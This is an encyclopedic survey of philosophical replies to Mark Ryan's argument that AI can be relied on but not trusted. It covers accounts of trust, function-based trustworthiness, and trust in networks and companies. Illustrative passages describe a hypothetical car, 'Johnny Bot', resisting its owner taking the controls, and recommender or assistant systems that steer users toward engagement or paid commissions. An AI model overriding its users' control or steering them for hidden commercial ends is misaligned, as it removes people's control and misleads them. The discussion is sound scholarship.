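# Responses to Mark Ryan's claim that AI cannot be trusted

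## Ryan's argument that AI can be relied on but not trusted

"Trustworthy AI" is a policy term that became prominent in April 2019, when a High-Level Expert Group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which define it as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Few people object to these goals, but there is dispute over the word "trustworthy" and what the group applied it to. The group conceded that people do not usually call machines trustworthy, but still called for trustworthiness in the AI technology itself, as well as in the designers and organisations behind a system and the social and technical setting around it.

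In *In AI We Trust* (2020), Mark Ryan, a philosopher then at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argued that people can rely on AI but that AI is not the kind of thing anyone can trust, so the phrase "trustworthy AI" rests on a mistake. He accepts that people can trust developers and companies. His paper gave an argument for a complaint already made by Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI. As soon as the group's guidelines came out, Metzinger called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" and wrote, "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy," in a piece that became the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

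### Reliance and three accounts of trust

Suppose someone with an early train to catch sets an alarm clock and also asks a flatmate to knock at six. If the clock's battery dies, they are annoyed. If the flatmate was awake and remembered but couldn't be bothered, they have a different kind of complaint, which they can make to the flatmate directly. They only rely on the clock, meaning that they act on the supposition that it will do what they expect. They trust the flatmate, which involves reliance plus some further element.

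Annette Baier, whose 1986 essay shaped much of the later discussion, distinguished trust from mere reliance by what happens when things go wrong. Trust, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Richard Holton made the same distinction in 1994. Ryan builds on both and sorts theories of trust into three accounts.

On the rational account, the sleeper trusts the flatmate if the sleeper weighs the evidence and predicts that the flatmate will knock. The flatmate's reason for knocking does not matter.

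On the affective account, trust depends on why the trusted person acts. Joshua Hatherley's *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes Baier's description of trust as reliance on another's "good will toward one, as distinct from their dependable habits". Karen Jones added that the trusted person should be moved by the very thought that someone is counting on them. The flatmate, for example, knocks because they care whether their friend makes the train.

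Ryan associates the normative account with Onora O'Neill, among others. On this account, the flatmate ought to knock because they said they would. The sleeper holds them to their word and can blame them if they don't knock.

### Five conditions, of which AI meets three

Ryan turns these accounts into a checklist for the sentence "A trusts B to do X".

| Condition | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Does AI meet it, according to Ryan? |
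|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has confidence that B will do X | required | required | required | yes |
| A believes B is competent to do X | required | required | required | yes |
| A is vulnerable to what B does | required | required | required | yes |
| A may feel betrayed if B fails | not required | required | required | no |
| A thinks B has a certain motive | any motive will do | goodwill towards A | commitment to the relationship with A | no |

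Ryan reaches the "yes" answers with fairly little argument. He cites a survey in which half of 1,000 Americans said they feared AI, but replies that people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. He treats competence as an engineering matter, using chess programs as an example of a weakness that engineers overcame, and leaves moral competence for later. Anyone riding in a self-driving car is plainly vulnerable.

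But the alarm clock would also meet these three conditions, because the sleeper has confidence in it, thinks it competent, and misses the train if it fails. Holton holds that people can rely on something without being sure that it will happen, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers agree. On this view, even vulnerability does not distinguish trust from reliance. Ryan's case against trusting AI therefore has to rest entirely on betrayal and motive.

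Ryan argues that only full moral agents can betray anyone. He thinks people may be justly disappointed by a computer that will not start, a lift that is out of order or a dog that tears up the couch while its owner is at work, but they have not been betrayed. He takes a harder case from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car with a humanlike driver called Johnny Bot. In the scenario, Tavani needs to get his wife to hospital and tells Johnny to run a red light. Johnny refuses, and resists when Tavani tries to take the controls. Tavani feels let down, but he grants that it would be unfair to call this betrayal because the software left Johnny no freedom to do otherwise.

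### Why prediction is only reliance

AI does satisfy the rational account, and Ryan says so. His answer is that the rational account is not about trust at all.

Ryan's main example, taken from Nancy Potter, is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women know this. They can rely on him because they can predict his conduct and plan around it, but it seems wrong to say that they trust him. If he lapsed, they would be disappointed but hardly betrayed. On the rational account as Ryan describes it, the employer's clean record is enough for trust, and Ryan takes that as a reason to reject the account.

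He adds two arguments from O'Neill. First, people sign peace treaties with those who have broken their word before, and grant them amnesties, so trust is possible despite a poor record. Second, competent judges with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but they aren't all expected to trust that person equally.

Most readers will take Potter's case to show that trust differs from prediction, but a defender of the rational account could reply that the women trust the employer for exactly as long as the sanctions remain in place. The treaty example is weaker. Former enemies can have excellent grounds for predicting compliance that have nothing to do with past conduct, such as exhaustion or the losses another war would bring. The example therefore counts only against accounts that base trust on predictions from past conduct, not against all accounts that base it on prediction.

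Ryan quotes the philosopher Carolyn McLeod's remark that the employer could not betray his staff, and explains in brackets that they had placed no trust in him to begin with. Here the absence of trust explains the absence of betrayal, whereas in the argument about AI Ryan infers the absence of trust from the impossibility of betrayal. The employer is also a full moral agent who could betray somebody else, so his case shows that people can rely on someone without trusting them, but not which kinds of thing can be trusted.

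### Why AI fails the other two accounts

The affective account requires a trustee to have the trustor's interests at heart, act from goodwill, and be favourably moved by being trusted. Ryan allows that engineers may program an AI with motivational states and imitations of emotional reactions, but he argues that it cannot feel satisfaction or suffering, so nothing matters to it, including its own decisions. He treats this lack of feeling as a settled fact about the systems he discusses and defends it only briefly.

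On the normative account, a trustee must understand the relationship, be free to judge whether honoring the trust would be right, and be "an appropriate subject of blame" if they break it. Ryan gives the example of a friend who asks him to keep secret that there is a kidnapped politician in the basement. A genuine trustee can recognize that they ought to break this trust.

Most of Ryan's discussion here is about a separate question, who should answer when an AI does harm. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines open a gap in responsibility, because nobody controls them closely enough to be fairly blamed. Ryan replies that someone must still answer. If a highly automated car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to use the car's autonomy as an excuse, and manufacturers who could do so would probably build faster and test less.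 That is a good reason to hold manufacturers responsible, but a less direct reason to think an AI could never be answerable as well. For that claim, Ryan depends on the understanding and freedom he says a trustee must have.

### The practical worries and the proposal

Ryan thinks that calling AI trustworthy devalues trust between people, encourages users to see a human character in a machine, and lets developers and deployers shift their responsibility onto a product. These worries are partly independent of the rest of his argument, since a reader could share them without accepting the five conditions, or accept the conditions and doubt that a word has such effects. Ryan gives no example of a company that escaped blame because people called its system trustworthy.

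Ryan has the same worries about the view of Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology. Coeckelbergh agrees that artefacts do not meet the usual criteria for trust. But he suggests that robots can appear to people as something like social others, and that to that extent people may have "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust" in them. Ryan argues that this is misplaced trust, and that it misleads users about what the machine is and obscures who is responsible for it.

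This reply commits Ryan to a weaker claim. He takes the notion of misplaced trust from O'Neill, for whom a person fooled by a deceiver really does trust the deceiver. If trust in AI is misplaced, then people do trust AI, and Ryan can claim only that they should not. Yet he also says that the owners of the computer and the dog cannot be said to have trusted them at all. He moves between denying that there is any trust in such cases and calling the trust a mistake. The second position is easier to defend, and it is all he needs against the expert group.

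Ryan proposes dropping the phrase "trustworthy AI" or replacing it with "reliable AI", and working to make the organisations that use AI, and the people in them, trustworthy. He rejects Jeff Buechner and Tavani's suggestion that trust in a mixed network of people and machines extends to the machines.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the reasoning runs as follows. The steps in italics carry the weight.

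1. *Trust is what the rational, the affective or the normative account describes, and there is no further option.*
2. *Trust is open to betrayal. Where failure could only disappoint, there was only reliance.*
3. The rational account has no place for betrayal, so it describes reliance.
4. The affective account requires goodwill, goodwill requires feeling, and AI feels nothing.
5. The normative account requires a trustee whom others can rightly blame, and nobody can rightly blame an AI.
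6. So people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it.
7. Only something that people can properly trust can be trustworthy, so no AI is trustworthy.

In step 1, Ryan claims more than he shows. He calls his three accounts "dominant" and the "most prevalent", which leaves room for others, but his conclusion drops that qualification. At least one well-known theory doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. *Limits of trust in medical AI* explains that, for the political scientist Russell Hardin, to trust someone is to believe that one's own interests are encapsulated in theirs and that they have the right motives. This is more than prediction, and it isn't obviously goodwill or duty either. Hardin's theory probably wouldn't support trust in AI, since a system would need interests of its own to encapsulate anyone else's.

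Other theories place the difference between trust and reliance in the person who trusts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* lists as an open question whether someone who monitors another person beyond a certain point really trusts them. If trust differed from reliance only in the absence of checking, people could trust machines, and some clearly would. Coeckelbergh's own position goes further. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) summarizes it as the view that trust is a precondition of acting within a community at all, and that people seldom notice it until it breaks down. None of these theories is clearly right, but Ryan's argument requires each of them to be wrong or to exclude AI on its own grounds, and he does not address them individually.

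Step 2 matters even more, because step 3 depends on it. Several philosophers reject step 2, and it also seems to conflict with Ryan's own account of his conditions, which he says lie on a sliding scale. A relationship must contain "many of these components" to count as trust, and his examples show that each can be present only to a small degree. Someone may trust a partner who has cheated before, but with little confidence, or trust a friend with a secret about a third person, where there is little vulnerability and little prospect of betrayal. AI meets three of the five conditions, and it is hard to see why three would not count as "many".

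The view can be repaired by distinguishing low from zero, since the friend could still betray a little, whereas the lift cannot betray at all. Ryan probably has this distinction in mind, and it makes his view consistent. But it means that trust requires all of the conditions rather than many of them, so the last two become strictly necessary. The checklist gives no reason why they should be, so the reason has to come from step 2 again.

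### Narrow AI only

Ryan restricts his claim to narrow AI, which he defines as systems designed and used for specific or limited tasks. He excludes general AI, which would have human-like abilities in all areas and solve unfamiliar problems without help, because the expert group was concerned with narrow systems and because general AI was "still speculative" in 2020. The general-purpose models now in wide use fit the definition of narrow AI poorly, since people use the same model to answer a tax question, fix a broken program and revise a wedding speech. Read literally, Ryan's argument therefore does not cover these models.

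Ryan's argument may still apply to general-purpose models. Steps 4 and 5 concern feeling and blame, and a system does not gain feelings or become open to blame just by handling more kinds of task. But Ryan assumed that narrow systems lack both and never argued that broader ones do, so that question remains open. For this reason, Andrea Pedeferri's 2021 summary of the paper, also titled *In AI We Trust*, reads the conclusion as "not yet". It adds that a conscious AI would not necessarily be a moral agent, so such a system might satisfy the affective account of trust and still fail the normative one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) considers Ryan's objection for general-purpose assistants and finds it useful mainly as a warning about anthropomorphism and about companies using the word "trustworthy" to appear ethical.

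The breadth of general-purpose AI is a bigger problem for Ryan's replacement term, "reliable AI". He says competence need only cover the act entrusted. A tumour detector's task is known in advance, so calling it "reliable" has a clear meaning. But users choose the task each time they use a general-purpose model, so calling it "reliable" is incomplete without specifying the task.

In *We're only human after all*, Ryan (2024) criticises another phrase from the same guidelines, "human-centred AI". He argues that it allows large technology companies to look ethical while committing them to very little, which he calls "human-washing". He made a similar complaint about "trustworthy" four years earlier. He was aware of the newer models, since he mentions the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but he does not return to whether anyone can trust them.

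## The case that AI systems themselves can be trusted

Ryan's argument fails if people can have a kind of trust that his three accounts leave out, one that doesn't require the trusted party to have feelings or be open to blame. Several philosophers have tried to describe this kind of trust. Some were responding to Ryan, and others to Joshua Hatherley, who reached the same conclusion about medical AI in the same year. One was writing about trust in objects such as climbing ropes as well as in software.

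### Reliance without checking

Hatherley's *Limits of trust in medical AI*, which first appeared in 2020, contrasts two people. Stan, a thief, has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday for a month, and he relies on her to do so again so that he can burgle her house. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, makes an appointment with Dr Smith, his doctor of 15 years. Only Brendan trusts the person he relies on. Hatherley's explanation is that Dr Smith can act from goodwill and owes Brendan proper treatment. An AI has no motives and cannot have obligations, so he thinks trusting one would be like trusting the sun to rise. He worries that if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have to defer to it and patients will end up relying on something they cannot trust.

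Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò replied in *Trust does not need to be human* (November 2020). They argue that nobody should simply assume that trust describes relations between humans. On their account, a doctor who trusts a medical AI relies on it while doing little to monitor or control whatever makes it trustworthy. Trust therefore differs from mere reliance in how the doctor behaves, and it doesn't require the AI to have any particular inner life.

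A hospital gives a doctor a tool that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. At first she also assesses every patient herself and compares the results. She learns where the tool tends to go wrong and discusses how it works with the engineers. After a year she acts on its predictions without redoing them. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, count this as "paradigmatic" trust, because her belief that the tool is trustworthy led her to stop checking. Her trust is also justified, since she has good grounds for that belief. A doctor who holds the same belief but cannot check the predictions, and wishes she could, does not trust the tool in this sense. A colleague who stops checking because the screens are easy to use and his friends like the product trusts it without justification. Another colleague finds the tool useful and believes it is trustworthy,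 but he still looks for obvious errors.

By trustworthiness, Ferrario and Loi mean, at least initially, reliability, so their account counts a great deal as trust. On this account, someone who sets an alarm clock and doesn't keep waking up to check it trusts the clock. Hatherley introduced Stan as a person who plainly doesn't trust Jane, but Stan would count as trusting her if he stopped watching her house and just turned up the next Monday. Checking also comes in degrees, and there is no obvious point at which doing less of it turns reliance into something else. Unmonitored reliance therefore seems to differ from ordinary reliance only in degree, and Ryan could accept the whole account as a description of one way of relying on things.

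Ferrario and Loi write that trust is, in a sense, "simply reliance in the absence of monitoring", and contrast this with a tendency among philosophers to moralise it. They also find the idea implicit in the BBC Reith Lectures of O'Neill, whom Ryan associates with the normative account. She warned there against trying to rebuild public trust through ever tighter control, since control expresses a lack of trust. The absence of monitoring is plausibly part of trust between people too, but on its own it gives someone who is let down no grounds for complaint except their own decision to stop monitoring.

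*Intentional machines*, another defence of trust in medical AI, attributes something like motive to AI systems in the form of "technically mediated intentions". It treats intentions as an aspect of trust, alongside reliability and competence. Intentions that reach a machine through its design presumably began with its designers, though, so this defence may support trust in the designers instead.

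### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

A novice climber may rely on her rope completely while worrying about whether it will hold, and it would be odd to say that she trusts it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), concludes from cases like this that one form of trust consists in not questioning. A climber who trusts her rope in this way accepts without thinking that it will hold, and tends to dismiss the question when it comes up, though strong enough evidence can reopen it. Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because nobody has enough attention to keep re-examining everything they depend on.

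This distinguishes trust from reliance more clearly than the absence of checking does. Another driver once swerved across a country highway and hit Nguyen head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers just as much as before and would have judged their goodwill the same, but he could no longer drive without suspicion. He argues that he had lost his trust in them. Climbers can acquire trust through practice. The trainer Arno Ilgner has beginners jump off a little above their last anchor point repeatedly until they are bored. Many of them already had excellent evidence that modern ropes don't break in normal use, and the drill gets them to stop thinking about the rope.

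Nguyen accepts Baier's test, which treats a readiness to speak of betrayal as a sign of trust, so he has to explain how an object could betray anyone. He cites people who do talk this way, such as Betty Berzon, who lived through a severe earthquake and wrote that betrayal by the ground "feels like the ultimate treachery". He starts his explanation with the body, noting that people say their memory or their hands have betrayed them, although a memory has no goodwill and has never promised anything. On his account, the failure is so disturbing because the memory was part of how the person thinks and acts, and it has stopped working as a part should.

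Nguyen argues that when we trust outside things unquestioningly, we treat them much like parts of ourselves. A driver attends to her steering about as little as to her own hands, and if it fails she reacts far more sharply than she would to a collapsing bookshelf. Someone who lets Google's ranking direct their attention has similarly made the search engine part of their thinking. By contrast, a payroll department that lets its staff down may make them furious without making them feel betrayed. Nguyen concludes that betrayal depends more on how closely something is integrated into a person's life than on broken commitments.

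Sanford Goldberg replies that anger at a failed device is really aimed at the people who made it. Nguyen answers that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, not what its manufacturer intended, and that people also trust the ground, which nobody made.

Nguyen's claims are modest. He does not think that objects deserve moral criticism, he does not reject the accounts of trust between agents, and he describes the reaction to a failed object as alienation, which he calls a type of betrayal or at least something close to it. Ryan could therefore reply that betrayal is a wrong someone commits, so an earthquake cannot betray anyone. But he would still need a further reason to reserve the word "trust" for relationships in which one party can wrong the other, because Nguyen has described an attitude that people ordinarily call trust and that clearly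 goes beyond acting on a supposition.

*Making Trust Safe for AI* (2023) points out that accounts of trust centred on agents also limit people's ability to distrust things that are not agents. If trust cannot apply to a face-recognition system, then arguably distrust can't either, and a critic who distrusts the system makes the same mistake as a company that asks people to trust it. Ryan can say that the critic should call the system "unreliable" instead, but that word does not fit a system that very reliably does something objectionable.

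Nguyen's account is about what it is to trust something, but the dispute over "trustworthy AI" is about what deserves trust. On Nguyen's account, a climber who stops questioning a rotten rope trusts it, even though the rope does not deserve trust.

### Trustworthiness as meeting obligations

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) answer Ryan with their own account of trustworthiness. They mention him only in a footnote, as someone who holds the opposite view.

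They start by complaining that policy documents list features such as safety, fairness and explainability without explaining why those features belong on the list, or what makes a system that has them trustworthy and not merely reliable. They think the existing philosophical theories, which ought to help with this, are too human-centred. They argue that questions about whether a factory robot or a self-driving car is trustworthy clearly have answers, and that those answers would stay the same if the machine turned out to have no goodwill or character. This will not persuade anyone who already agrees with Ryan, since he would say that the answers concern reliability.

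Katherine Hawley's theory looks more promising for machines. For Hawley, trustworthy people avoid leaving commitments unfulfilled, whatever their motives. One could treat an AI's design as its commitments. Simion and Kelp test this with a cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest, most common tumours. The system does everything its design requires, so by this standard it is as trustworthy as a rival that does find them. Hawley could reply that taking on a role brings further commitments, but Simion and Kelp object that there is no general design plan for "cancer-diagnosis AI" from which such commitments could come. A self-driving car that refuses every destination is also a problem for this approach, because it breaks no commitments but nobody would call it trustworthy.

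On their own account, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. An AI is maximally trustworthy at a task if and only if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its function-based obligations to do that task, and lesser degrees of trustworthiness depend on how close it comes to this. The unqualified claim that an AI is trustworthy is true when the AI comes close enough for the context, which also determines which tasks matter. For example, a doctor's patients and the hospital's stakeholders may have different tasks in mind when they call her trustworthy.

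The obligations can come from two kinds of function. A thing has a design function if its maker intended it to do something. It has an etiological function if things of its type have done something beneficial in the past and this helps to explain why such things still exist. Pumping blood is an etiological function of hearts, while cutting is both a design function and an etiological function of knives. Where the two conflict, the etiological function takes precedence. This lets Simion and Kelp say that the cancer system fails in its obligations even though it follows its design perfectly, because diagnostic systems continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, and this one misses simple tumours.

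They also use the account to decide when a feature belongs on the policy list. They think a credit-scoring system has to be explainable because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system does not need to be especially explainable to patients, who they say would understand little of the explanation.

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi questions whether having a function creates an obligation. Choi imagines a bioengineer who creates a woman with a mind set on navigating vehicles. She survives because she is good at it, yet she has no obligation to navigate, so Choi asks why a satnav should have one. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that things with functions ought to fulfil them only when working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody ever installs breaches no obligation. This reply limits the obligation but doesn't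 explain where it comes from, and Choi's navigator could be working normally in normal conditions and still have no obligation to navigate.

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks critics should grant that AI systems can have function-based obligations, because these are no more mysterious than the sense in which a heart should pump blood. This seems right, but "obligation" means little here, since an alarm clock ought to ring in the same sense. Function-based obligations require neither the understanding nor the openness to blame that the normative account demands.

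Choi also objects that an AI could earn trust by doing more than it has to. Suppose one device has an obligation to navigate, and another has no such obligation but is just as strongly disposed to navigate. The second seems at least as trustworthy. Kelp and Simion answer that many actions that seem to exceed an AI's obligations are obligations of some kind, and that the rest don't affect trustworthiness. If two nurseries have identical records and one hands out a sticker every Friday, parents may prefer that one, but it is no more trustworthy.

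### The video recommender

Carter's own objection concerns which kind of function counts. The function of a cancer-diagnosis system is to represent something accurately, whereas YouTube's recommender system functions to keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue. When the video that most accurately matches a viewer's interests differs from the one more likely to keep them watching, the system favours the latter, and researchers have linked this to its disproportionate recommendation of conspiracy videos.

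If all functions create the relevant obligations, the recommender is maximally trustworthy so long as it keeps people watching as well as possible. Carter calls that a "non-starter". If only representational functions count, most AI systems cannot be trustworthy. Carter's example is AlphaCode, a DeepMind system whose function is to produce useful code, which would be classed with the recommender without justification. Rune Nyrup, in a reply that Kelp and Simion discuss, also objects that the account counts too many systems as trustworthy. He would derive an AI's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practice it is part of.

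Kelp and Simion accept that all functions count and deny that the result is absurd. They say the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories or doing the morally right thing, because neither is its function. They compare it to a gang member who is trustworthy because he promptly carries out the killings his boss orders. They think the moral reasons to use the recommender cautiously, change it or drop it have no bearing on how trustworthy it is. They reject Nyrup's alternative partly because it could impose moral norms on any machine that takes over a human role, including those on a production line.

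The reply works for trustworthiness at a named task but is less convincing about the person doing the trusting. The gang member is trustworthy to his boss, but his victims would be foolish to trust him. Similarly, the recommender serves the company that wants people to keep watching, while the viewer wants something worth watching and doesn't want to be misinformed. Kelp and Simion can agree that the recommender isn't trustworthy at informing people, but only in the sense that any device is untrustworthy at a task outside its function. Their account can support the viewer's complaint that the recommender lets them down only if informing viewers is already part of its function.

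The reply also weakens Kelp and Simion's explanation of the policy lists, because fairness and safety now contribute to trustworthiness only when they are part of a system's purpose. The European Commission's expert group required trustworthy AI to be ethical whatever its purpose, but a system built to deceive pensioners could count as trustworthy at that task under Kelp and Simion's definition.

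### Betrayal and the colleague's sandwiches

Fei Song objects to the account using Ryan's own test, betrayal. She argues that if AI could be trustworthy, it could also betray people, and it can't. She prefers to keep the goodwill account, which rules out trustworthy AI now but not in the future, when AI might have the right kind of agency.

Kelp and Simion first dispute Ryan's logic, then his conclusion. They argue that being trustworthy doesn't make it permissible for others to trust you. For example, a prankster might spread so much false evidence against an honest person that nobody should trust that person. This is true but doesn't help much, because Kelp and Simion also want to explain how trusting AI can be rational. Trusting AI must be possible if it is ever rational, so Song's question about betrayal still needs an answer.

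Kelp and Simion's better answer uses Hawley's example of a colleague, John, who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, and you may be disappointed if he doesn't. But you aren't entitled to expect them of him, so you wouldn't be justified in feeling betrayed. Kelp and Simion infer that betrayal requires an entitlement to expect something, and that such entitlements come from norms. An AI's function subjects it to norms, they argue, so people are entitled to expect things of it, and it can betray them.

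Choi's paper offers the basis for a reply. He distinguishes duties that one person owes to another from things that are simply right to do. Rich people may have an obligation to give to the poor even if the poor have no right to the money, in which case the poor would have no grounds for feeling betrayed by a rich person who kept it. Betrayal therefore requires an obligation to somebody, such as the one John would have to you if he had promised you a sandwich. The hospital and the manufacturer plainly owe the patient a good deal, but it is hard to see to whom a diagnostic system owes its diagnosis.

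Kelp and Simion's fallback is to give up betrayal as the test of trust. People say that they trust their new, well-maintained car and distrust their neighbour's old wreck. If only agents can betray, and only what can betray can be trusted, all these people are mistaken about their own attitudes, and their mistake needs explaining. The official motto of the United States is "In God we trust", though believers hold that God's perfect goodness leaves no risk of betrayal. This is a good case against requiring a real risk of betrayal, but it gives less support to the view that machines can be trusted, because God, as believers think of him, has the goodwill that the affective account requires. The car is the stronger example. Ryan would probably answer that "trust" is loose talk for reliance there, but that is the claim in dispute.

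They also argue that patients need to trust AI, because AI systems now detect some cancers much better than doctors do, and patients who don't trust these systems may refuse to rely on them and be harmed as a result. But if patients are wary because they doubt the diagnoses, they lack evidence that the systems are accurate, and Ryan doesn't object to giving them that evidence.

### Trusting a system that nobody can explain

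Even the engineers who build a modern AI system often cannot say why it produced a particular output, so evidence of its accuracy may be all that anyone has. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that the lack of an explanation need not rule out trust, because the kinds of trust that are appropriate for AI do not require one, though other kinds plausibly do. Ning Fan's *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025) takes the opposite view, that opacity disqualifies a system as an object of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, sides with Baron, whom he describes as claiming that a sound inductive basis, such as a long record of correct results, can make it appropriate to trust an unexplainable system.

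Whether a good track record is enough depends on what it has to justify. It can justify the doctor in no longer checking her sepsis tool. Explanations may be of little use to her for this because, as Ferrario and Loi observe, reading an explanation to decide whether a suspicious output is an error is itself a form of monitoring. A good record can also let a climber stop worrying about a rope. But John's excellent record with sandwiches entitles his colleagues only to predict that it will continue. If trust requires more than prediction, Baron and Robertson have defended only reliance on opaque systems, and Ryan never opposed such reliance.

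Fan's worry has some force even when the question is only whether to rely on the system. A track record supports predictions about cases like those it covers. If the hospital starts admitting a different kind of patient, or the manufacturer updates the software, the doctor has to judge whether the old results still apply, and she can't learn which differences matter from a list of past successes alone.

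## Whether trust belongs to the system or to the people behind it

Ryan thinks that trust belongs with the people behind an AI system and the organisations they work for. For example, if a software update might have changed how a sepsis tool behaves, the doctor should probably call the manufacturer. Someone there knows what the update did, and she can blame them if they don't tell her. Other philosophers want to extend trust to a network of people, organisations and software that includes the tool.

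### Trusting a network

In 2011, Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani argued that people can trust a network of human and artificial members, and that responsibility can be spread over both. They borrowed Margaret Urban Walker's idea of diffuse, default trust. People walking through a city expect strangers to behave as people there normally do, though they rarely think about it and couldn't list the strangers they are trusting. Buechner and Tavani apply the same kind of trust to mixed networks such as an eBay auction, which involves technical staff, financial advisers and developers whom most bidders never meet.

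Ryan answers that eBay's users trust the company, and perhaps its staff, to protect them from scams, but that they only rely on the website to work and on its algorithms to suggest related items. He sees no reason why the complexity of this arrangement should turn reliance on software into trust.

He also uses one of Buechner and Tavani's examples against them. A passenger who gets bad service on a flight may resent the airline without resenting any particular employee, because the airline owed them decent service. Ryan argues that if trust in an airline doesn't extend to its staff, trust in a company shouldn't extend to its AI either. That seems right, but a passenger can still trust a particular flight attendant for other reasons. The example shows only that belonging to a trusted organisation isn't enough to make someone or something trusted, so Ryan still needs his arguments about feeling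 and blame to rule out trust in AI altogether.

Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, agrees with Ryan that current AI is at best reliable, but applies the phrase "trustworthy AI" to the network of the technology, its designers, the companies and the surrounding legal and social institutions. On Song's account, the network is trustworthy if the technology is reliable and the other members are trustworthy, which requires goodwill.

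Kelp and Simion reply that a network betraying someone is no more plausible than an AI doing so. This reply is fairly weak, since a network contains people who can betray and an AI doesn't. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a network can inflict systemic racism or sexism even when everyone in it means well and all the machines work, yet on Song's definition the victims can and should trust it.

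Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) don't discuss this objection in *Beyond the algorithm*, but their revised account suggests an answer. They divide the network into the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the social and legal system. Fairness is one of the attributes the network must have, so an unjust network falls short even if its members are kind.

Their main concern is how to reach a single verdict when some parts of a network are better than others. They rank the attributes, with the technology's reliability at the top, and set a minimum for each that depends on the setting. In medicine, the minimum for reliability might be 95%. If *a*ⱼ is a network's score on attribute *j*, *τ*ⱼ is the minimum, and *u*ⱼ is a function that turns the score into a value, the network's trustworthiness *V* is:

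*V* = *u*₁(*a*₁) + *u*₂(*a*₂) + … + *u*ₘ(*a*ₘ), provided that *a*ⱼ ≥ *τ*ⱼ for every high-priority attribute.

If any high-priority attribute falls short, the network is untrustworthy and its other strengths can't rescue it.

They apply this to two imaginary breast-cancer detectors. One is about 95% accurate across different groups of patients, but its developers aren't open about its faults, the doctors lack training, and the law doesn't settle who is liable for mistakes. The other is less than 70% accurate, and its doctors also lack training, but its developers openly describe its faults and the law protects patients. They conclude that both networks are untrustworthy, and that the one with the less accurate detector is worse because it fails on reliability.

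Song and colleagues expect many readers to prefer the network with the honest developers. One of their replies is that different settings in the formula would reverse the ranking. But if people can adjust the formula to fit their intuitions, they can't use it to check whether those intuitions are right. Song and colleagues had also objected to simple weighted sums because accuracy and goodwill have no common scale, and adding up the values in their own formula has the same problem. The minimums are more useful, because they stop a company from using an accurate detector to make up for hiding its failures.

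### Responding to trust

In *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023), Pepijn Al defends Ryan's conclusion by asking what trust is for. Al draws on Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson to argue that trust and trustworthiness help people cope with being vulnerable. For example, a parent who leaves a child with a neighbour is safer if the neighbour treats being counted on as a reason to stay in. Trust can protect people in this way only if the trusted party can respond to it. Al argues that narrow AI cannot, and that people should trust those who can respond and be held responsible.

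*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024) objects that Ryan applies expectations about trust between people to AI without justifying the move. Al had already offered a justification, which is that trust between people shows what trust is supposed to do. Al also allows that animals and institutions could respond to trust, whereas Ryan put the dog that tore up the couch in the same category as the broken lift.

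How the argument applies to general-purpose models is less clear. If a user tells a chatbot that they will take whatever dose of a medicine it names, the chatbot may answer more cautiously. That counts as responding to trust if responding just means behaving differently when someone is counting on you. But if it means caring about the person or recognising an obligation to them, Al's argument depends on the same claims about AI as Ryan's.

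### Friends and services

In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier gives a more practical reason for looking at the people behind AI. He compares asking a friend to take a package across town with paying the post office to deliver it. Trusting the friend depends on knowing what they are like, while trusting the post office, which he calls social trust, depends mainly on laws and technologies that make strangers behave predictably. Social trust works on a much larger scale, because a global delivery company could not rely on friendship.

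Schneier worries that people will treat AI assistants as friends when they are services. The assistants talk like people and learn intimate details about their users, and the companies behind them benefit from the confusion. An assistant might recommend a hotel because it is the best deal or because the hotel paid the AI company a commission, and the user can't easily tell which. Schneier therefore wants laws that bind these companies, including fiduciary duties like those that require doctors and lawyers to act in their clients' interests. He also wants public bodies and non-profit groups to build their own AI models.

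Schneier describes social trust as "no more than reliability and predictability", which Ryan would call reliance. This is a problem for Ryan's proposal that people should trust companies instead of their products. Schneier thinks corporations behave as badly as the law and their reputations let them. If so, a well-regulated AI company is like Potter's sexist employer, whose fear of legal sanctions makes him reliable but, for Ryan, not trustworthy. To be trustworthy by Ryan's standard, the company would also need some commitment to its users.

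### The phrase "trustworthy AI"

*Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) separates Metzinger's charge of "conceptual nonsense" from his criticism of the politics behind the phrase "trustworthy AI". Metzinger called trustworthy AI a "marketing narrative invented by industry", and in 2020 he and Coeckelbergh, who was also on the expert group, wrote that its few ethicists had been a fig leaf. The conceptual and political complaints are independent, since industry can market a coherent idea. Metzinger also argued, independently of both, that an untrustworthy government or corporation can use good, robust AI to behave unethically more effectively.

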